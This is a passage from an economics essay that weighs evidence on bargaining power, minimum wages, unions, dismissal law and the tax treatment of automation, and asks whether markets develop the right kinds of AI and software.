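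MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) reached a similar result without a fixed formula. They studied contracts that no court can enforce, which both sides keep only because they value the relationship. They found many possible equilibria, which divide the surplus differently. So an economist may not be able to predict what people will earn, even with a complete description of the technology and the workforce.

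### Bargaining power and American pay

The Economic Policy Institute uses these models to explain why most Americans' pay has grown so slowly. Since the late 1970s, pay has grown almost as fast as productivity only for the top tenth of workers. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) attributes this to deliberate decisions that weakened workers' bargaining position. Governments failed to protect unions from hostile employers, left the federal minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerated high unemployment. In the formula, p kept rising while these decisions lowered b and s.

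Bivens and Zipperer call technology an "alibi" for these decisions. Their best example is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth accelerated, but unemployment was low and pay rose broadly. They also point out that Americans moved between occupations less after 1980 than before, although one would expect more movement if computers had been transforming work unusually fast. About 13% of employment shifted between occupations in the 1970s, compared with 9% in the 1980s and 6% in the 2000s.

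They are less convincing when they cite slow productivity growth as evidence against the technological explanation. A technology can raise demand for some workers and reduce it for others without making the whole economy much more productive.

### The skills and technology explanation

The main rival explanation is that technology raised the demand for educated workers. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy set it out in 1992, and Claudia Goldin and Katz later described American history as a race between education and technology. In their model, the pay gap between graduates and other workers changes each year by roughly:

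(growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) ÷ 1.4

The 1.4 is Katz and Murphy's estimate of how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. Suppose technology raises the relative demand for graduates by 4% a year. If their relative supply grows by 5% a year, the wage gap shrinks by 0.7% a year. If supply growth slows to 2.6%, the gap widens by 1% a year, even though technology is changing no faster.

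This fits the late twentieth century well. The gap shrank in the 1970s, when the number of graduates was growing quickly, and widened in the 1980s, when that growth slowed. Bivens and Zipperer cite the slowdown against the technological explanation, because it means demand did not accelerate. But Goldin and Katz's explanation requires demand only to grow, not to accelerate. In the example, if demand had not grown at all, the gap would have shrunk by 1.9% a year even after the slowdown in supply.

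The pay gap between graduates and other workers can't explain much of the inequality that has developed since 2000, because the gap has grown much more slowly since then. The Economic Policy Institute, adjusting for differences such as age and sex, estimates that graduates earned about 35% more per hour than other workers in 1979, 63% more in 2000 and 67% more in 2023.

Even if the skills explanation is right, policy still shapes wages, because the supply of graduates depends heavily on public schools and the price of college. A government that neglects education widens the pay gap, just as one that weakens unions may.

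### The dominant firms explanation

Other economists emphasise differences between firms. In 2020 David Autor and colleagues argued that labour's share of income fell mainly because "superstar" firms, which spend relatively little of their income on wages, had gained market share. Suppose an industry has two firms, one that pays out 70% of its income in wages and another that pays out 50%. If the second firm's share of the industry's income grows from a fifth to a half, labour's share falls from 66% to 60%, even though neither firm has changed the percentage it pays in wages.

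The three explanations make different predictions, so evidence can help to choose between them.

| Explanation | What pay gaps should follow | Why labour's share should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker bargaining power | Union strength, minimum wages and unemployment | Many firms pay out less of their income |
| Skills and technology | The supply of graduates relative to demand | No clear prediction |
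| Dominant firms | Which firm or industry people work in | Firms with low labour shares grow |

The tight labour market of 2021 to 2023 supports the bargaining explanation. Bivens and Zipperer cite research finding that young workers without degrees got large pay rises in those years, although many people had expected the pandemic to speed up automation at their expense. The episode suggests that low unemployment can raise low pay quickly without any change in workers' education, though a supporter of the skills explanation could reply that employers simply needed more of these workers.

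Evidence on monopsony fits the Economic Policy Institute's account less well. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study of American manufacturing from 1976 to 2014, in which workers earned on average 65% of what they added. The gap between pay and product narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and then widened. If weaker bargaining power explained the slow pay growth of the 1980s, the gap should have widened in that decade. Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers model production, and manufacturing is only part of the economy, but the timing is a reason to doubt that weaker bargaining power fully explains slow pay growth.

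Bivens and Zipperer conclude that governments should strengthen workers' bargaining position and largely leave AI alone, whereas Daron Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson also want to influence which kinds of AI companies develop. Bivens and Zipperer give the example of hiring software that rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months. They argue that banning it would have helped some unemployed people at the expense of others, because the real problem was a shortage of jobs.

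This is good advice while workers still produce a surplus to bargain over, but the 40 clerks no longer do. The firm won't pay a clerk more than the $10,000 a year that the software costs, and she can earn $30,000 elsewhere. However strong the clerks' union is, it can now bargain only over their compensation for losing their jobs.

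## What happens to pay and jobs when the rules change

Models of monopsony and bargaining allow a range of wages for the same work, but they don't show how wide that range is in practice. Legislators and judges have often changed the rules on pay in one place but not in another, which lets economists compare the results.

The results can be hard to interpret because Clark's theory implies that raising pay above the marginal product reduces employment, but not by how much. If employers cut hiring only slightly when labour gets more expensive, a minimum wage can raise the total income of low-paid workers even in a perfectly competitive market. Small job losses are therefore compatible with both perfect competition and monopsony. Only evidence that employment holds steady or rises counts clearly against Clark's theory.

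Economists often summarise such evidence with the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in jobs divided by the percentage change in average pay that a law causes. At −0.1, a law that raises pay by 10% removes 1% of jobs, and the workers as a group earn almost 9% more. At −1, job losses roughly cancel out the gain.

### New Jersey in 1992

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase and again about eight months later. Starting pay in New Jersey rose by 10%. The average New Jersey restaurant went from 20.4 full-time-equivalent jobs to 21.0, while the average in Pennsylvania fell from 23.3 to 21.2. Relative to Pennsylvania, New Jersey gained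 2.76 jobs per restaurant, or 13%.

Most of this difference comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on assuming that New Jersey's restaurants would also have shrunk without the law. That assumption has some support, because New Jersey restaurants that already paid at least $5, which the law barely affected, lost about 2.2 jobs each, almost the same as those in Pennsylvania.

But managers' answers over the phone may be inaccurate. Neumark and Wascher (2000), in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, used payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains and found that New Jersey employment fell by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania. Changes in employment varied three times as much in the telephone data as in the payroll data, which suggests many of the telephone answers were wrong. Card and Krueger replied in 2000 with government payroll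 data, which showed no clear effect on jobs.

If pay rose by 10%, fast-food workers as a group would have earned about 5% more even after losing 4.6% of their jobs, though the people who lost those jobs would not have shared in the gain. Still, neither side found anything like the tornado that Clark expected from a minimum wage.

### Counting jobs across the United States

*The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) studied 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016, so its results are less likely to be a fluke than those from a single state. It compared the number of jobs below the new minimum that disappeared with the number that appeared at or slightly above it. For example, if a state raises its minimum to $10 and loses 50,000 jobs that paid less but gains 48,000 that pay between $10 and $15, it has lost 2,000 jobs overall.

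Over the five years after a minimum wage increase, affected workers' pay rose by 6.8% and the number of jobs by 2.8%, though the margin of error on jobs included a loss of about 3%. Employers did not seem to replace less-educated workers with better-educated ones. Some people earning up to $3 more than the new minimum also got a rise, but only if they were employed before the increase. That fits Solow's view that employers care about what their staff consider fair.

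The exception was industries that sell to distant customers, particularly manufacturing, where the own-wage elasticity was about −1.4. The estimate is imprecise, but at that rate a 10% pay rise would eliminate 14% of jobs and leave workers as a group worse off. Factories compete with factories in other states and countries, whereas restaurants mostly compete with others nearby that face the same law.

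In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) reanalysed the same increases with a method that Cengiz and colleagues had used as a check, and generally found significant job losses. They object that Cengiz and colleagues divided the number of jobs by the state's population, which tends to fall after an increase. If a state with 1 million jobs and 2 million people loses 1% of both, it has 10,000 fewer jobs but the same ratio of jobs to people. The losses appeared when Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez divided by a fixed population instead.

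Whether it is better to divide the number of jobs by population depends on why population falls. If people leave because jobs have gone, dividing by the current population hides the job losses. But states that raise their minimum wage may also grow slowly for other reasons, such as expensive housing. In that case, some of the missing jobs would have gone anyway, and dividing by population corrects for that.

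Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez also count losses of jobs that pay far more than the new minimum, arguing that higher minimum wages cause some firms to close, so well-paid staff lose their jobs too. Cengiz and colleagues regard large losses among well-paid workers as a sign that something else has gone wrong in a state's economy, because minimum-wage workers account for only about 2% of production. They seem right to doubt that the minimum wage causes such large losses, though some firms surely do close because of it.

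More recent data allow a longer comparison. Since 2013, 30 states have raised their minimum wage above the federal $7.25 and 20 have not. Dube (2026), in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, calculates that by 2023–2025 restaurant pay had grown 7.7% more in the states that raised it, and restaurant jobs per resident had grown 0.3% more. Comparing only neighbouring counties on either side of a state border gave 4.2% more pay and 0.5% fewer jobs. The job estimates have margins of error of about 3 percentage points, so a modest loss is still possible, and the objection about population applies here too.

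### Why reviews of the same research disagree

Economists disagree about what the published studies show. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) assembled 70 papers on American minimum wages published since 1992 and, where possible, asked the researchers which estimate they preferred. About 79% of the estimated employment effects were negative, and 46% were negative and statistically significant at the 5% level. Neumark and Shirley concluded that the evidence points strongly towards job losses among less-skilled workers.

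In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Dube and Zipperer (2024) reviewed 88 studies and concluded that minimum wages have a fairly modest effect on jobs. The median elasticity among published studies was −0.13, meaning job losses cancel about 13% of the potential gain in earnings. For studies published since 2010, the Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* gives a median of −0.04.

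Both reviews can be right, because Neumark and Shirley mainly counted how many estimates were negative, while Dube and Zipperer measured how large they were. If every study had found an elasticity of −0.1, all the estimates would be negative and workers would still keep nine-tenths of the gain. The size matters more to a legislator who wants to raise the total income of low-paid workers, but someone who thinks it wrong to put anybody out of work for other people's benefit may care more about the sign.

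Published research on the minimum wage may also be skewed. Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley examined 64 American studies in 2009 and found signs that journals had favoured results showing job losses. After correcting for this, they found little effect on jobs.

### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour for fast-food workers at chains with more than 60 locations nationwide. The new minimum was about 77% of the state's median wage, according to *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026). Cengiz and colleagues had found no sign of growing job losses for minimum wages up to about 59% of the median, so California's law tests the effects of a minimum well above that level.

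Researchers broadly agree that average fast-food pay rose by 7–8%. This is much less than the 25% rise in the minimum, presumably because many restaurants already paid more than $16 and smaller chains were exempt. Researchers disagree about the effect on jobs. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates a loss of 1.5% or 3% after one year, depending on the data source, and about 3.5% after two years in both sources. Dube's estimates are mostly smaller, and some show job gains. The table converts his elasticities into changes in jobs, assuming a 7% pay rise.

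| Estimate | Change in fast-food jobs |
|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | −3.5% |
| Dube, simple comparison with other states | −1.3% |
| Dube, other states reweighted to match California's past | −0.3% |
| Dube, full range of 32 estimates | −2.0% to +1.8% |

The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the law. Researchers often estimate this with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other places whose past employment closely followed California's. There are many reasonable ways to build one, and Clemens, Edwards and colleagues built over a thousand in *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (October 2026).

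Dube also found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the increase, as one would expect if restaurants had been keeping pay low and tolerating high turnover. Lower turnover may also explain some of the apparent job losses. If a worker quits and a replacement starts in the same pay period, payroll data can count two employees for one position, so lower turnover can reduce the count even when no positions are cut.

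Other researchers have looked for cuts in hours. *Simply Can't Wait* (Pandit, 2025) used mobile-phone data to count devices that stayed in a restaurant for more than four hours, and estimated that on-site staffing fell by about 8% relative to full-service restaurants and shops. Some of this fall could come from shorter shifts, because a worker whose shift is cut from five hours to three is no longer counted. The Washington Times (2026) reported on interviews by researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which restaurant owners and managers described shorter hours, lost overtime and more automation. Managers know their own restaurants, but interviews in California can't show what would have happened without the law, and owners have reasons to dislike it.

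Fast-food workers as a group earned 3–4% more, even if 3.5% of jobs disappeared. The payroll data record earnings per worker, so the 7% rise already accounts for any cut in hours.

### Who pays for a higher minimum wage

Customers seem to pay much of the cost of a higher minimum wage. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compared four Californian metropolitan areas with 17 others and found that restaurant and takeaway prices rose by 3.3–3.6% more in California through December 2024. A household that spends $300 a month on such food would pay about $10 more. Grocery prices did not rise faster in California, so general inflation is an unlikely explanation.

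In Marginal Revolution's interpretation (*The CA Minimum Wage Increase*, 2026), the law mainly transferred money from customers to workers and was probably not a big win for workers overall. Poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on fast food, so some of the money probably came from people who earn no more than the staff. Marginal Revolution attributes the lost jobs to higher prices and lower sales, not to robots replacing workers.

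Rising prices do not fit the simplest monopsony model, in which a minimum wage leads firms to hire more people and sell more, so prices should fall. Card and Krueger found the same problem in New Jersey, where meal prices before tax rose about 4% faster than in Pennsylvania. They accepted that the models that could explain their results on jobs could not explain their results on prices. But employers may have some power over both wages and prices. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2024) found that wages at McDonald's rose faster than prices as minimum wages climbed to $15, which suggests that owners paid part of the cost.

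The best evidence on who pays for a higher minimum wage comes from Hungary, which nearly doubled its minimum wage between 2000 and 2002. Péter Harasztosi and Attila Lindner estimated in 2019 that consumers paid about 75% of the cost and firm owners about 25%. Job losses were small overall but larger in industries where firms had difficulty raising prices. Cengiz and colleagues found the same pattern in American manufacturing.

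### Making it easier to leave

A minimum wage limits how far employers can use their power over pay, while other laws reduce that power by making it easier for workers to leave. The studies that Caldwell and colleagues collected had a median labour supply elasticity of 1.9, but more recent methods often give higher figures. In 2022 Ihsaan Bassier, Arindrajit Dube and Suresh Naidu followed workers moving between employers in Oregon and estimated an elasticity of about 4. An employer facing that elasticity would pay workers 80% of their marginal product, according to the monopsony formula.

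Non-compete clauses stop people from joining a rival or starting one, so limiting them makes it easier to leave a job. Oregon banned them for most hourly-paid workers in 2008. Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr compared those workers with similar people elsewhere and estimated that the ban raised hourly pay by 2–3% on average. Few hourly workers had signed a non-compete, so the gain to those who had may have been much larger. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that these workers then moved between jobs 11% more often and that new recruits earned about 4% more.

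A ban on non-competes could be inefficient if employers respond by training people less, since trained workers can take their skills to a competitor. Starr found in 2019 that firms in states with average enforcement of non-competes provided about 14% more training than they would have with no enforcement, but paid about 4% less. But Matthew Johnson, Lipsitz and Alison Pei found that stricter enforcement substantially reduced patenting, perhaps because fewer people could take ideas to new firms.

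A ban on non-compete clauses mainly hurts employers who relied on them and helps rivals who want to hire their staff. By Hale's reasoning, a ban also withdraws the state's help from the employer's side of the bargain, because courts would otherwise enforce the clauses. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024, but a Texas court set the rule aside before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

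### Unions

American inequality fell sharply while unions grew in the 1930s and 1940s, and rose as unions declined. Many other things changed in those years, and until recently there was little data on individual union members before 1973. In 2021 Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu filled that gap with old opinion polls, mainly by Gallup, which covered about 980,000 people from 1936 onwards.

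"Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century" found that American union households have earned roughly 10–20% more than otherwise similar households since 1936. When union membership peaked in the mid-century, members were less educated than other workers and more likely to be non-white, so the higher pay went disproportionately to people who would otherwise have earned little. To test whether unions caused inequality to fall, the paper used the 1935 law that protected the right to organise and the federal government's wartime support for unions in war industries, both of which helped unions grow faster in some states than in others. It concluded that unions explain a significant share of the fall in inequality from the mid-1930s to the late 1940s. Wartime production also increased demand for low-paid workers, however, so the unions' exact share is hard to establish.

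Shareholders seem to bear some of the cost of unionisation. David Lee and Alexandre Mas examined union elections at listed American companies between 1961 and 1999 and estimated that a union victory reduced a company's market value by about $40,500 per unionised worker, a loss that took 15 to 18 months to appear in full. But they found almost no effect when they compared narrow victories with narrow defeats. A union that wins by a few votes may be too weak to get much from the employer.

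Unionising can also hurt workers. Sean Wang and Samuel Young found that successful union elections reduced employment and made plants more likely to close, particularly in manufacturing. The effects were larger at firms with several plants, which can shift work to places without a union. A plant that closes because its owner shifted the work may have been able to pay union wages and still make money. In such cases the job losses reflect both the cost of the union and how employers chose to respond to it.

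Erling Barth, Alex Bryson and Harald Dale-Olsen found in 2020 that higher union membership raised both pay and productivity in Norwegian firms. Norway lets members deduct union fees from their taxable income, and the researchers used changes in this subsidy that led more people to join in some firms than in others. Norwegian unions and employers cooperate more than American ones do, so the result may not carry over to the United States.

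### Worker seats on German boards

Since the early 1950s, German law has required many companies to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the managers. Critics predicted that owners would stop investing because workers would use their seats to claim the returns.

In 2021, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used a change in the law to study the effects of having worker directors. Stock corporations founded after August 10, 1994 no longer had to give workers board seats if they had fewer than 500 employees, but slightly older companies still did. The researchers compared similar firms founded just before and just after the cut-off. Firms with worker directors had more capital, both in total and per worker, and outsourced less. The study found no clear effect on profits or pay.

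The result counts against both the theory that giving workers power scares away investment and the hope that board seats would raise wages. Workers with a third of the votes cannot block the owners. The seats may mostly help managers and staff exchange information, as Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer concluded from a similar law in Finland. That law applied to firms with at least 150 employees and had at most small positive effects on pay and job security, so it probably added little to firms' costs.

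The largest German companies must give workers half the seats on their supervisory boards, though the shareholders' side normally has the deciding vote. The 1994 change did not affect that rule, so the study cannot show whether stronger representation would have done more to raise pay or harm investment.

### Dismissal protection

The evidence that protecting workers can reduce efficiency is stronger for dismissal law. From the 1970s, many American state courts created exceptions to dismissal at will. Some held that a staff handbook or a manager's assurances could amount to an implied contract not to dismiss people without good reason.

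David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab compared states before and after such rulings and found in 2006 that the implied-contract exception reduced the share of people in work by 0.8–1.7%. At first the loss fell mostly on women, younger people and the less skilled, who were presumably more often looking for jobs than trying to keep them. Two other exceptions, one protecting people dismissed for reasons contrary to public policy, such as refusing to break the law, and the other requiring employers to act in good faith, had no robust effect on jobs or pay.

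In 2007 Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied how such rulings affected manufacturing plants. Fewer people moved in and out of jobs, fewer new firms opened, plants used more capital per worker, and total factor productivity fell. Economic theory predicts these effects if firms keep people they would rather replace and buy machines to avoid hiring. But employment also grew strongly after the rulings, which theory does not predict, and Autor, Kerr and Kugler called their findings "suggestive but tentative".

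Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian, however, found in 2014 that the same kinds of rulings encouraged patenting and the creation of new firms. They suggest that employees take more risks with new ideas if an employer can't dismiss them once the idea succeeds. Both effects are possible, since a rule that makes a routine factory less flexible may help a research laboratory. But the two studies conflict on whether new firms become more or less common.

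In 1990 Italy extended protection against unfair dismissal to firms with fewer than 15 employees. Marco Leonardi and Giovanni Pica found that average pay hardly changed, but people who moved to a new job started on lower pay, while those who stayed in their jobs lost nothing. This supports Kaplow and Shavell's point that wages adjust to legal rules, but it also shows that the cost need not fall on the people who benefit.

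### How far rules can move pay

How far rules can raise pay with little loss of jobs depends on how easily employers and customers can avoid them. Rules seem able to raise pay a lot in restaurants, which have to be near their customers, but only a little in factories. Cities may also have less room to raise pay than states, because customers can cross a city boundary more easily than a state one. *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities* (Karabarbounis, Lise and Nath, 2025) found substantial job losses in restaurants and shops after Minneapolis and Saint Paul introduced large minimum wage increases, although the losses were about half as large in comparisons of establishments within the same neighbourhood.

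The estimates from California help show where job losses begin to grow in fast food. If Clemens and colleagues are right, the own-wage elasticity is about −0.5 when the minimum wage is 77% of the median wage, several times the usual estimate for smaller increases. Serious job losses would then begin somewhere between 59% and 77% of the median. If Dube is right, they would begin at a higher level. No American state has set a general minimum as high as 77% of its median wage, so nobody knows how one would affect employers less able to raise prices.

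Job losses also differ from efficiency losses. When a customer pays 15 cents more for a burger and the money goes to the cook, the money is only transferred. Society loses only if people stop buying burgers they value at more than the cost of making them, or if cooks end up idle or in less useful work. By this standard, the dismissal rulings may reduce efficiency more than a moderate minimum wage does, even where they save jobs, because they can keep people in work that is no longer worth doing.

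Economists still disagree about how minimum wage increases affect jobs in the long run. A restaurant with an existing kitchen can't easily change how many cooks it needs, but one that opens next year can choose a layout that needs fewer. Job losses would therefore grow as new restaurants replace old ones. The losses estimated by Clemens and colleagues do get larger in the second year in one of their two data sources. However, restaurant employment in the 30 states that raised their minimum wages has kept pace with the other 20 for more than a decade. Those states raised their minimums gradually, though, while California's fast-food chains had to pay the full $20 from the first day.

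## Whether markets choose the right amount and kind of automation

Rules on pay and dismissal affect which machines firms buy, but firms can only buy machines that somebody has developed. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people decide what to invent, and where and how. People often talk as if nobody made these decisions, and as if engineers simply discover what is possible and competition forces firms to use it, an attitude Korinek calls "techno-fatalism". How well the decisions turn out depends partly on whether the most profitable machines also do society the most good.

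### Software that saves money and wastes resources

In the example of the 40 clerks, the firm gains more than the clerks lose when the software costs $0.4m a year. If the software cost $1.5m a year instead, the firm would still buy it because it would save $0.5m a year, but the clerks would lose more than the firm gained.

| Per year | Software at $0.4m | Software at $1.5m |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | +$1.6m | +$0.5m |
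| 40 clerks | −$0.8m | −$0.8m |
| Total | +$0.8m | −$0.3m |

The firm compares the cost of the software with the clerks' wages of $50,000 each, but the clerks can earn only $30,000 elsewhere. If that lower wage reflects what they would produce there, the more expensive software uses $1.5m of resources a year to free people for work worth $1.2m. Any software that costs between $1.2m and $2.0m a year would then be profitable for the firm but wasteful for society.

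Economists call the extra $20,000 a rent, meaning pay above what a worker could get elsewhere. A union may have won it, or the firm may pay it to keep its staff motivated. While the clerks keep their jobs, the rent merely moves money from the firm to them, but it gives the firm a reason to spend real resources on replacing them.

The firm and the clerks could in principle avoid this waste. If the clerks accepted $35,000 each, they would cost the firm $1.4m, less than the software, and would still earn $5,000 more than elsewhere. But the firm may still buy the software to avoid the resentment that a 30% pay cut would cause.

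A law that made the firm pay the clerks' full loss of $0.8m would also prevent the waste. The firm would still buy the software at $0.4m, but not at $1.5m, because the compensation would exceed its savings. People usually defend compensation as fair, but here it also makes the firm's decision efficient. The law would discourage hiring, as such laws usually do, and a court would find it hard to predict what each clerk will earn.

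The net loss of $0.3m also depends on what the clerks produce in their new jobs. If their new employers have monopsony power and pay $30,000 for work worth $40,000, those employers gain $0.4m, and even the more expensive software produces a net gain of $0.1m.

Research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggests that firms do aim automation at work that pays rents, and that this reduces workers' earnings. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites this research and adds that such automation may lower overall productivity, as long as the share going to managers and shareholders grows by more than the total shrinks. But evidence that firms target well-paid work doesn't show how often automation lowers productivity, since the $0.4m software also replaces well-paid clerks.

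### Five kinds of technology

Even if every wage accurately reflected what people could produce elsewhere, firms might still develop the wrong machines. Korinek points out that the first theorem of welfare economics covers the use of existing resources, not technological progress. Its proof assumes a fixed list of production plans open to each firm, and an invention adds to that list. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that society would be better off if developers had worked on something else. That isn't evidence that they should have, so a critic still has to explain which inventions are missing and why.

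Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think "pro-worker" AI is missing. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that expertise is well paid only if it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost any adult can learn to be a guard within days.

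They distinguish five kinds of technology, all of which raise output per hour.

| Kind | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Capital-augmenting | A faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
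| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter lets a technician do what once took a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | May rise or fall |
| New task-creating | Electricians learn to install fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

They regard only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. A better cable stripper could let electricians work twice as fast and still not help them, because customers may not want twice as much wiring.

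The same technology can lead to different products. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides untrained people through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for certified mechanics. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. A third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with hardly any established workers to compete with.

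The balance between automation and new work changes over time. In the United States, labour's share of income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century despite extensive automation, and more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. After 1980, automation mainly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require more education. Labour's share of manufacturing value added fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. This history doesn't show that a government could have changed the balance.

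### Why developers might build the wrong tools

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give several reasons to expect too little pro-worker AI. Managers may automate to weaken a union or capture workers' rents, and developers then build what those managers want to buy. The leading AI companies already specialise in selling automation software, and start-ups often build products to sell to these companies. Many AI researchers also aim for artificial general intelligence, which the three economists describe as machines that exceed all human capabilities. The economists see this aim as an ideology that draws effort away from tools for workers.

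Their evidence that the market has gone wrong is thin. They acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes. In the version of their paper published by Brookings, an American think tank, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the National Bureau of Economic Research version they write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment". The weaker wording is easier to defend because, as the three economists accept, some developer should eventually sell pro-worker tools if firms would profit from them. The argument about rents is stronger, because a firm that pays rents has a lasting reason to prefer automation.

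They also argue that AI is often better suited to helping experts than to replacing them. A machine that works alone has to be almost flawless, but an expert can benefit from an adviser that sometimes makes mistakes. This advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable, so it may not last long.

They propose nine directions for policy:

1. Promote pro-worker AI in health care and education.
2. Build up expertise in AI within government.
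3. Fund research on how AI can work well with people.
4. Award public money through competitions.
5. Tax the hiring and training of workers no more heavily than equipment and software.
6. Enforce antitrust law against dominant AI companies.
7. Give workers a say in how AI is developed and used.
8. Give people more control over AI's use of their expertise and creative work.
9. Loosen occupational licensing, so that workers with better tools can take on more tasks.

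The proposal for health care and education is the most practical, because the government already pays for about 43% of American health care and 92% of spending on schools. It has to decide what to buy whether or not it wants to influence technology. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money to adopt electronic records and penalised those that didn't, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that governments can change which technologies people use, but not that they choose well.

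Most of the other proposals have little to do with rents. Looser licensing would even encourage expertise-levelling, which the three economists do not count as unambiguously pro-worker. Of all the proposals, tax reform most directly affects a firm's choice between a worker and a machine.

### How the United States taxes workers and software

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that taxes take between 25.5% and 33.5% of labour income. The equivalent rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

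This gap can cause waste. Suppose an employer pays $25 an hour for a job. The worker keeps $18 after tax and would not work for less. A machine that does the job for $24 an hour saves the employer $1. If she then stops working, society spends $24 an hour to replace work she would have done for $18, and the government loses $7 an hour in tax.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving from the rates of the 2010s to these would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. If the taxes on labour and capital could not change, a 10% tax on automation would raise employment by 1.1%. However, they estimated that even the move to the best rates would benefit people only as much as a 0.38% rise in their consumption.

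Congress has since reduced taxes on software and equipment further. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how much of the return on a new investment goes to taxes. Its method differs from the 2020 paper's, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| New investment by a corporation | Before the 2025 tax law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
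| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The new law lets firms deduct the whole cost of software and equipment from their taxable profits at once, instead of over several years. The Congressional Research Service expects this to raise business investment by only about 1.4%.

Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, argues that firms have always deducted wages at once, so immediate deductions do not favour machines. A firm that spends $100,000 on either wages or software now reduces its tax bill by $21,000 in the same year. The last row of the table supports this argument, since investment in workers' skills already faced a very low rate. Michel accepts that employers pay payroll tax on workers and not on machines, but says that workers bear most of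 it through lower pay.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the 2025 law subsidises software relative to training, but not to the 2020 paper's argument, which concerns the whole gap between what an employer pays and what a worker keeps. Michel recognises that some people will work less if payroll tax lowers their take-home pay. Where pay can't fall, as at the minimum wage, the employer bears the tax and has another reason to buy the machine.

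Michel also notes that the top combined federal tax rate on corporate profits is about 40%, close to the top rate on wages. But that rate mainly affects very profitable investments. The 2020 paper is about machines that barely pay for themselves, and immediate deductions remove most of the tax on those.

Others want to tax AI directly. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes taxing firms on the tokens they use, the small units of text that AI models process. The tax would start low and rise gradually, and firms that trained their workers might get a tax credit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also favours taxing firms' use of AI rather than their profits if the aim is to discourage them from replacing people.

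A token tax is poorly targeted because it falls equally on AI that advises an electrician and AI that replaces one. The automation tax in the 2020 paper applies only to tasks at which people still have a comparative advantage, but a tax inspector would struggle to identify those tasks. Michel adds that a tax on computing would raise costs at every stage of production, because many firms use AI to make things that other firms then use. Senator Mark Warner's proposal to deny immediate deductions to businesses that control AI data centres has a similar weakness, since it would affect the amount of AI that companies can run but not what they use it for. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that the proposal would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

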